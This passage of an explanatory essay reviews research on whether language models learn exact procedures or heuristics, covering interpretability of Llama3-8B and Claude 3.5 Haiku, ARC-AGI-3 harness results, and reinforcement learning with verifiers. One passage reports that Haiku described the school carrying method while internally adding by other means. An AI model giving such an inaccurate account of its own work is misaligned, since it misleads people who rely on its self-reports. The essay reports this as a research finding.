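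The model had slightly more relevant heuristics, on average, for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right, so a shortage of heuristics does not explain its errors. But together they raised the correct answer's score by less on the problems it got wrong. Some neurons failed to respond to cases that fitted their pattern, and others responded but raised the correct answer's score too little. A model that works this way can fail on a sum that is no harder than similar sums.

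The researchers also looked for a change like grokking in copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved at different stages of training. The heuristics already produced most of the correct answers in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic. They became more like their final form as training went on, and the researchers found no sign that a separate algorithm replaced them. This fits Chollet's claim that training on a great many sums need not produce the exact procedure.

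However, Llama3-8B receives each number up to 1,000 as one token, without the separate digits that column-by-column addition needs. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that process one digit at a time might work differently. The results also don't apply directly to a model that writes out its working, which would need only single-digit facts at each step.

### Parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

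*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined a wider range of tasks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The Anthropic researchers built an approximate copy of Haiku out of 30 million features that are easier to interpret than its neurons. They used the copy to trace which features influenced which others, then tested their explanations by changing the features in Haiku itself.

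Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One estimates that the total is near 92. The other uses the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. The same combination of rough size and last digit solved 347 + 286. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. A model's own account of its method is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside it.

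Haiku can also apply this narrow fact about digits outside arithmetic problems, in text that calls for addition only implicitly. The same feature became active when Haiku was about to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

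The researchers also prompted Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku could have produced "Austin" through a memorized link from "Dallas" and "capital", or by identifying the state first. They found features for Texas between the prompt and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, Haiku's output changed to "Sacramento". The model had therefore combined two facts, but a direct link from Dallas to Austin also supported the answer.

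Haiku also showed signs of planning when it wrote rhymes. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", it activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended with "habit". They also activated features for a chosen final word in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended its line with that word 70% of the time. A model that only predicts the next token can therefore prepare for a word several tokens ahead. Presumably training favours this because the planned ending helps predict the words that lead up to it. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans.

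Haiku uses many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a suitable synonym in each language. According to a summary from Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. This suggests that representations become more abstract with scale, although the comparison covers only two models.

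These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts it captures only a small fraction of what the model does. The interventions are good evidence that the mechanisms exist, but the study can't show how often Haiku relies on them.

### Predicting orbits without the law of force

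Finding intermediate steps such as Texas doesn't show that a model has learned the laws behind its data. To test whether a model learns such laws, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the planets' positions as tokens and learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly, even for new solar systems.

Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between a planet and its sun is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. If the model had learned this law, it should have needed only a few examples of forces to predict the rest. Vafa and colleagues trained it on the true forces at 1% of the points along the planets' paths in our solar system, but it predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

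The researchers then trained the model on forces from thousands of solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Searches on five samples gave five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave the true masses and positions to a simple method that copies the nearest known cases, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

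In a smaller test, three large language models, including OpenAI's o3, received the path of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions were again poor. These models had been trained on a great deal of physics, so the errors may have come more from failing to recognize which law applied than from not having learned it. The test is weak evidence either way because it used only five solar systems.

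*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the original model received positions. That model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval an unrelated token, so it had to learn from the data which positions were close together, but learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues represented positions as ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

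Predictions improved, but whether the model represented forces depended on how many past positions it could read. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

where $a_t$ is the acceleration that gravity causes. A model that can read only the last two positions needs to work out the acceleration, which is equivalent to finding the force. A model that can read a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Probes found this difference. In the table, a value of 1 means that a probe could recover the quantity perfectly.

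| Positions the model can read | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model given a hundred positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Training for good prediction therefore favoured Kepler's description over Newton's, and improving the model at this task would not have led it to forces. Training on orbits that are not ellipses, such as those of planets that pull strongly on each other, might change that, but Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets. Their result does not conflict with the theorem about agents and world models, because the theorem concerns systems that can achieve many different goals and this model had only one task.

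Liu and colleagues used probes but did not intervene, so they haven't shown that the short-sighted model uses the force it represents. They also knew in advance that two positions are enough under Newton's laws. Limiting the model to two positions is a much weaker hint than building the laws into the network, but a scientist who didn't yet know the law wouldn't know to choose that limit.

### Associations, mechanisms and frontier models

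Associations and mechanisms inside a network both consist of learned links, and a single answer can draw on both, as Haiku's answer "Austin" did, so they are not real alternatives. The distinction between exact procedures and heuristics is more useful. Kepler's ellipses are an example of a very good heuristic. They describe a real regularity and are very accurate, but only as long as nothing other than the sun noticeably pulls on the planet.

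Training has produced both exact rules and heuristics, so the strong claim that it can yield only memorized fragments is false. But nothing found so far suggests that a model generally replaces its heuristics with exact rules once it performs well. I think the arithmetic results are the clearest reason to doubt that this happens, because addition has a short exact procedure and is common in text, yet Llama3-8B and Haiku both used partial rules when they answered in one step.

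We can infer much less about frontier models from this evidence. Many of the networks studied were built for a single task, and Haiku was a small model even in 2024. DeepSeek-V4 has over a thousand times as many parameters as OLMo-2-1B. Current models also write long chains of thought, in which thousands of steps build on each other. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku produced individual tokens, but even a complete explanation of each token would still not explain why a long argument succeeds.

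Inspection is also poorly suited to finding new concepts. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers have to know what to look for before they can train a probe, and they could look for force only because Newton had already described it. The Anthropic method doesn't need a hypothesis, but people still have to label the features by reading the texts that activate them. If a frontier model had a useful concept that no person has, researchers might see only a feature they couldn't name.

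## Tests of large models on unfamiliar tasks

Nobody can yet explain how a frontier model's internal computations complete a long argument, so most evidence about such models comes from their answers. But a correct answer may be memorized, so researchers take a task that a model does well, change it so that memorized answers no longer help, and measure how far the score falls. If the model was using a general method, its score should fall only as much as the change makes the task harder for anyone. Most disputes about these tests are over how much harder that is, which is difficult to estimate.

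### Familiar tasks with one thing changed

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues altered eleven tasks this way in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One was two-digit addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 8 is followed by 10. Carrying works as it does in base 10, but with nine in place of ten. In 27 + 62, for example, 7 and 2 make nine, which is written as 10, so the last digit is 0 and the 1 is carried. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, so the total is 100. GPT-4 was nearly perfect in base 10 but much worse in base 9, even when it wrote out its steps.

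Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to count up by one in the unfamiliar bases. It usually succeeded, so it had not simply misunderstood the instructions. It added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Familiarity is the most likely explanation, because base 16 needs letters as extra digits and is no simpler than base 9. Still, GPT-4 got far more base-9 sums right than it would have by guessing, which suggests that it had learned part of the general method but applied it unreliably.

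In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, changed much less. They turned 100 school word problems from a popular test called GSM8K into templates, then generated new versions with other names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, but GPT-4o lost only about 0.3 percentage points. On 100 problems, a model whose true accuracy is 95% will typically miss that figure by

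$$\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / 100} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 points, through luck alone. For the best models, then, the new numbers made no detectable difference.

Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores far more, by up to 65%. The score of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, fell by 17.5 points. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five. The models had apparently learned that the numbers in word problems are meant to be used. Pupils learn the same thing, so a comparison with people would have made the result much easier to interpret.

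### Longer puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), another Apple team tested models on puzzles that they could lengthen without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all of which write a chain of thought, solved small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Including the solution procedure in the prompt barely helped.

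Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The Apple team had required the models to list every move, and 15 discs take 32,767 moves. At ten tokens a move, that is about 330,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. The team had also counted models as failing river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, in which six or more pairs of people must cross in a boat for three. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, models wrote correct programs.

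These objections rule out the longest puzzles as evidence, but Claude was already failing at ten discs, which require 1,023 moves and only about 10,000 tokens. If the model got one move in a thousand wrong, accumulating errors could explain most of those failures. Length cannot explain why Claude made around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in an eleven-move river puzzle. The Apple team suggested that larger river puzzles are rare on the web. That may be right, but the river puzzle also requires some search, while the Tower of Hanoi follows a simple repeating pattern.

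### Obscure programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) kept the problems the same but changed the language models had to solve them in, using five languages that programmers invented to be strange. Brainfuck has eight commands, such as moving along a tape of numbers or changing a number by one. A Befunge-98 program runs in several directions across a grid, Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions, and a Shakespeare program reads like a play. Each language can express any algorithm that Python can. But the code-sharing site GitHub lists 684,596 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare.

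The test has 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classic textbook algorithms, and a program must pass six checks to count as a solution. The best models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. In the strange languages, with the documentation in the prompt, the highest score was 11.2%, or nine problems, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 after up to five rounds of error messages. No model solved any problem in Whitespace. Three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. In an earlier study of a language derived from Python, examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples seem to help when they connect the new language to one the model already knows.

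This looks like strong evidence that the models' programming skill is tied to familiar languages, but the strange languages are also harder for people. In Brainfuck, even reading the number 47 requires combining two separate characters using steps of one. A good Python programmer would probably fail most of these problems on the first day too. Whitespace is a better test because its instructions are fairly conventional and are unusual mainly in how they are written, though long runs of blank characters are awkward for a system that reads and writes tokens.

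A programmer who needed a long Brainfuck program would probably write a translator from a simpler language. The models could not do this, because they had to answer with the program itself. Sharma and Chopra also limited each response to 32,000 tokens, which may have cut hidden reasoning short, since many services count that reasoning toward the limit.

The newest models tested on EsoLang-Bench were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both also scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at about the same time. Later models' results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the EsoLang-Bench scores may not last.

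### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI, a series of tests run by the ARC Prize foundation, grew out of Chollet's argument that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills. In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version in December 2024. On the second version, the best entry in a 2025 contest with a tight computing budget scored 24%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's model of that name had reached 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second.

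ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games. The player receives no instructions and must learn by playing what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is

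$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

Taking twice as many actions as the person therefore earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. ARC Prize planned to stop a model after five times as many actions as the person took, when finishing a level would still earn 4%. With that limit, a model that averages 0.4% can have finished at most a tenth of the levels, weighted by their share of the score. The low scores at launch therefore reflected failure to finish levels, not just inefficient play.

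They did not last. The figures below are for games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished, on its standard test set-up.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| March, in ARC Prize's later revision | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

On the day of Astra's release, ARC Prize also reported that the same model scored 99.9% on the same games when run in a different harness.

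### What the harness lets a model remember

OpenAI had studied the problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two ways the official harness removed information from the model's context. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only the list of moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material, as its own products do. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens.

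The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in response, Chollet said he considers it fair to use general settings available to any customer, but not a harness built for the test. A custom harness can contain the solution. In one trial with a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on one they did not.

ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, including preserved reasoning and summaries of long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two at different levels of reasoning effort:

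| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better on the Standard harness with no hidden reasoning than with a little. Perhaps with no hidden reasoning it wrote its reasoning in visible notes, which that harness keeps.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different harnesses. That criticism is correct, but the headline overstates the harness's role. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games and only gives the model access to its own earlier work. On the Standard harness, without the adapter, the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months. Memory also cannot fully explain the score with the adapter, because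 Sol had similar features in July and reached only 38.3%, on public games that had been easier for it than the unpublished ones.

The other leading companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, followed in November by 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. These models probably used the adapter, since Astra scored far lower without it.

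### How Astra compares with people

Although people solved every game, any one person may not have solved them all. The test measures scores against the second-best of ten first-time players, so OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the estimate usefully suggests that a score under 100% is not necessarily below human level.

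ARC Prize judged Astra by a different standard, the median number of actions taken by people who finished a level. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median excludes people who gave up, so the comparison is not unfair to humans. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

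Counting actions leaves out computation, which cost nearly 19,000 dollars for the adapter's 99.9% run. It also leaves out everything Astra learned before the test, so using few actions in a new game does not by itself show that the whole system learns efficiently in Chollet's sense.

Astra's notes partly show how it played. It recorded positions, rules and plans in its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate trial that let it run code, it wrote small programs for a maze game with guards. One found routes, others handled combat and patrols, and another checked its predictions against what happened. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it adds did not reveal its method, but Astra's notes influenced its next moves, and its programs carried out part of the task. This is good evidence of mechanistic reasoning, at least about worlds with a few exact rules.

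The games test less than real exploration would. ARC Prize says they have fixed mechanics and closed goals, and it does not regard Astra's score as proof of human-level general intelligence. A designer also gave each game a discoverable rule, using basic ideas such as objects and movement. Players must combine familiar parts in new ways to find that rule, but they can win every game without coming up with a concept that nobody had before.

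### Contamination and training for the test

Keeping the test games secret guards against contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in the training data. Sharma and Chopra cite a study of this problem in which researchers wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, and some models did up to 8% worse on them. Outsiders have to judge what a model has seen from indirect signs, such as how rare a language is on GitHub, or use material that appeared after training ended. OpenAI says that Sol won a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which was released after its training data ended, though many people had already written about the first game.

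Keeping a test's tasks secret does not protect it against targeted training, in which a developer trains a model on new tasks of the same kind. ARC Prize published 25 games, and a company could make thousands like them. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers targeted training a plausible reason for Opus 5's jump to 30%, though no one outside the company knows.

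The same article reports a helpful check using Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles run by Guanghan Ning. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable models, which scored around 20%. On Witness, it only tied with Fable 5, and its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move in a Witness game with common mechanics, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre. A single game is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with that explanation.

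Abilities gained through practice can be real. The network that Lake and Baroni trained on ever-changing word meanings could handle new words, and a model that has practised on thousands of invented games may be able to learn a new one. It is less clear how much the next task can differ from the practised ones. In late 2026, the company Artificial Analysis provided a wider check by rebuilding its index of model ability with a large share of secret tasks. Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reports that Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight. The new tasks were also deliberately more ambiguous, so contamination or targeted training alone can't explain the fall.

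Smaller models can also do well on one kind of unfamiliar task and poorly on another. In October and November 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3, while Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.55%. Being able to infer rules from worked examples, as ARC-AGI-2 requires, evidently did not enable them to find rules by exploring, as ARC-AGI-3 requires. Their ARC-AGI-3 scores were low even though its format had been public for seven months, but their developers may not have trained for it.

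### Failures that later models overcome

The leading models failed on ARC-AGI-3 for less than half a year, and part of that failure came from a test harness that caused them to lose information from earlier in the task. A low score therefore shows how one model performed in one set-up, and is weak evidence about what larger or differently trained models will do. The results on base-9 addition and the kiwi problem are now mainly evidence about the models of 2023 and 2024.

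A sceptic can reply that developers close each gap only after someone has found it. The first scores on each new kind of test, before anyone can train for it, would help decide between these views. They should rise from one test to the next if models are gaining general ability, but stay near zero if developers are closing gaps one by one. The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were near zero, which favours the sceptic, but the launch models were never run with the adapter's memory, so nobody knows how much the harness contributed to the low scores. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation for the next version, and running both harnesses from the first day would remove this uncertainty.

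## Learning by trial and search rather than by example

The chess models trained on amateurs' games outplayed those amateurs by avoiding their scattered mistakes, but they could not find a strong move that none of the amateurs would have considered. Imitation makes a move more probable because people played it, whereas reinforcement learning makes a move more probable because it led to a win, even if nobody has ever played it. A verifier, such as the scoring rules of a board game or a set of tests for a computer program, checks which attempts succeed. Because the system learns from its own attempts, its training data can move further and further from what people have done.

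### Go, chess and self-play

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, as Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond*. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. Lee won the fourth game with the help of a move that Google rated equally improbable, so people can find such moves too.

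According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* overview, the program used one network to propose moves and another to predict the winner. It first learned from expert games and then played against versions of itself. A program that only imitated experts would almost never choose a move they would play once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo also looked ahead, so it could favor an improbable move if the positions that followed looked like wins.

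Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dispensed with human games altogether in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, started with random weights and the rules of the game, then repeated this cycle:

1. For each position, the network gives every move a probability and estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
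2. A search simulates continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried often.
3. AlphaZero chooses moves for both sides this way until the game ends and the rules determine the result.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict both the result and the moves that the search preferred.

Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, training minimizes

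$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

where $z$ is the actual result and $v$ the predicted one, $\pi_a$ is the search's preference for move $a$, and $p_a$ is the network's probability for it. The second part is the same kind of loss that language models minimize when they predict tokens. AlphaZero's network thus learns by prediction as well, but it predicts the output of its own search, which is usually better than its first impression. The improved network then guides the next search.

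After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a champion chess program. The four hours are a little misleading, since 5,000 specialized chips were generating games the whole time. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It had also discovered for itself the twelve openings people play most often.

Go suited this method because a computer can simulate its rules exactly and quickly, neither player has hidden information, and every game ends in a clear win or loss. Silver and colleagues also mention features of Go that suited the network, such as rules that work the same way everywhere on the board. Chess lacks several of those features and AlphaZero mastered it anyway, so they were probably not essential. Self-play also helps in such games because the opponent is always about equally strong, so even a beginner that plays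 at random wins about half its games and gets useful feedback.

### The arithmetic of search

Suppose that a solution takes ten steps and that a system guesses each one correctly 1% of the time. If it can check only the finished solution, all ten guesses have to be right in the same run, which happens once in $10^{20}$ attempts. At a billion attempts a second, that would take about 3,000 years. If the system can check each step, it guesses the first step until it gets it right, which takes 100 guesses on average, and then moves on to the second. All ten steps take about 1,000 guesses. For $n$ steps with probability $p$ each, the average costs are

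$$\text{checking only the end: } \frac{1}{p^n}, \qquad \text{checking every step: } \frac{n}{p}.$$

Each guess the system needs has at least a one in a hundred chance, but the system would almost never have written the whole solution in a single run. A search can therefore get very far from the training data through associations that are each only somewhat unlikely. Training on the solution makes it easier to reach again. If each step's probability rises to 50%, the system produces the whole solution without any checking about once in a thousand attempts, and the next search can start from there.

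All of this depends on how accurate the check is. Suppose it accepts every right step but also one wrong step in 100. Out of 10,000 guesses, it accepts the 100 right ones and 99 wrong ones, so only about half of the accepted steps are right, and only about one finished chain in 1,000 is entirely right. If the system can reliably test finished chains, it can discard the bad ones and will need about half a million guesses in all. If it can't, it will have many plausible solutions, nearly all of them wrong, and training on them would reinforce the errors.

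A check can also be accurate but do little to guide the search. A proof checker can confirm that a step follows from the previous ones, but most valid steps bring the proof no closer to completion, so the search also needs a way to estimate progress. In Go, this estimate is a learned prediction of the game's result, which training keeps correcting against the results of real games.

### Does trial and error add abilities to a language model?

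When developers use reinforcement learning on language models, they often check only the final answer. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and the verifier compares the answer with the known one or runs a program's tests. A common method, called GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and gives attempt $i$ the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar r$ is the group's average, and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. (A small constant added to $\sigma$ prevents division by zero.) If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets a weight of 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. Training makes the correct attempt more probable and the others less so.

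If all eight attempts at a problem fail, each gets a weight of zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* that the model then learns nothing from the problems at the limit of its ability. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight attempts will contain a correct answer.

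To find out whether this training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. With a chance $p$ per attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If reinforcement learning only makes the model more reliable, pass@1 should rise while pass@256 stays about the same.

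In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

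Both changes can happen at once because training concentrates on what already works. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 drops from 96% to 50%.

The base models might have reached correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them. Among the hardest problems that the base model solved in GSM8K, a school-mathematics test, 24 of 25 had at least one valid chain of thought. The pattern was similar in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible. Models trained instead to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning had greater coverage than the base model even at large $k$, so in this comparison imitation added more than trial and error did.

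One reply was that the training had been too short. *ProRL* (2025) argued that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would change their result.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier tests found no new skills because the base models already did fairly well on the chosen problems, which left little for reinforcement learning to add. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, they taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combine two of them. For example, reversing "cat" and then doubling every letter gives "ttaacc". The model learned to handle combinations it had not seen, including combinations of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task whose basic operations the model already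 knew. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced neither result.

### What later experiments add

Several experiments indicate that models learn to combine skills only if their training tasks require it. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on two separate mathematical skills usually failed when a problem needed both, and scored near zero when a problem needed a new strategy. Yuan and colleagues also found that models that had practised functions only one at a time could not combine them. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69% on three-part problems after training on problems made by joining two others, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. Lake and Baroni's network had also learned to combine words by practising combination.

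The new skill can still be uneven. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 23 from 2, 3 and 7 as 7 × 3 + 2. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than it had in training, as well as expressions with unfamiliar structures. But it remained weak at expressions that nest to the right, such as $a - (b - (c - d))$, even when they took no more levels of combination than others it could solve.

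*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) provides evidence against new strategies. The researchers disguised arithmetic modulo 11 with arbitrary symbols so that their 1.5-billion-parameter model could not simply rely on familiar sums. In one kind of problem, the model had to find an unknown number that gives 5 when 3 is added and the sum is multiplied by 4. It could work backward, undoing the multiplication to get 4 and then subtracting 3 to get 1, or work forward, building an equation and solving it at the end. In the other kind, the model was given the starting number and had to find the result, which is easier to do by working forward.

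Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught one model only to work forward, another only to work backward, and a third to do either at random. All three began at about 80% accuracy on short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, the forward model levelled off at about 60% and the backward model at about 50%, while the third learned which strategy suited which problem and reached at least 95%. Neither of the other models discovered the strategy it lacked, but the model was small and trained for at most 1,000 steps, so this does not rule out discovery over longer runs. The models also became better at chaining many steps together. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count this as improving an old strategy, whereas Yuan and colleagues count combination as a new skill, so part of the dispute is about what counts as new.

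*Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a similar pattern for individual tokens. When a trained model prefers a different token from its base model, that token was usually already among the base model's leading candidates. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise attributes the improvement to changes in the model's outputs rather than in how it represents arithmetic errors internally. However, the base model may find every token in a solution plausible and still almost never write the whole solution. Ten choices that each had a 1% chance have a joint chance of $10^{-20}$. Changing the ranking of familiar choices can therefore create a new ability if the verifier rewards enough intermediate progress.

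Other studies report gains even when models get repeated attempts. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to work as an agent over many turns, and the trained model's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen. This is suggestive, but sixteen attempts may be too few, since the base model in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed tens or hundreds to catch up. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports a rise in pass@32, the share of questions solved at least once in 32 attempts, when reinforcement learning began directly from a partly pretrained model. When the model had first studied worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only made it more reliable. This difference in earlier training may explain some of the conflicting results, although 32 attempts are also few.

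Cai and colleagues used 256 attempts to find problems at and just beyond a model's limit. In each of three rounds, they showed it a teacher's reasoning for about twenty such problems, then continued with reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The models may have learned the new ideas from the teacher, however, as Yue and colleagues' models did when they imitated a stronger one.

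A model can sometimes get past its limit without a teacher. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a model that never solved a hard task and so learned nothing from it. When the researchers added easier versions of the task to the training data, the model gradually learned the hard version from correct-or-incorrect feedback alone. Easier versions work somewhat like checks on individual steps. A model with a 1% chance of getting each step right has a 1-in-10,000 chance of solving a two-step problem, which is low but within reach. Mastering that problem makes a three-step problem easier. Someone still has to know which easier problems lead toward the hard one.

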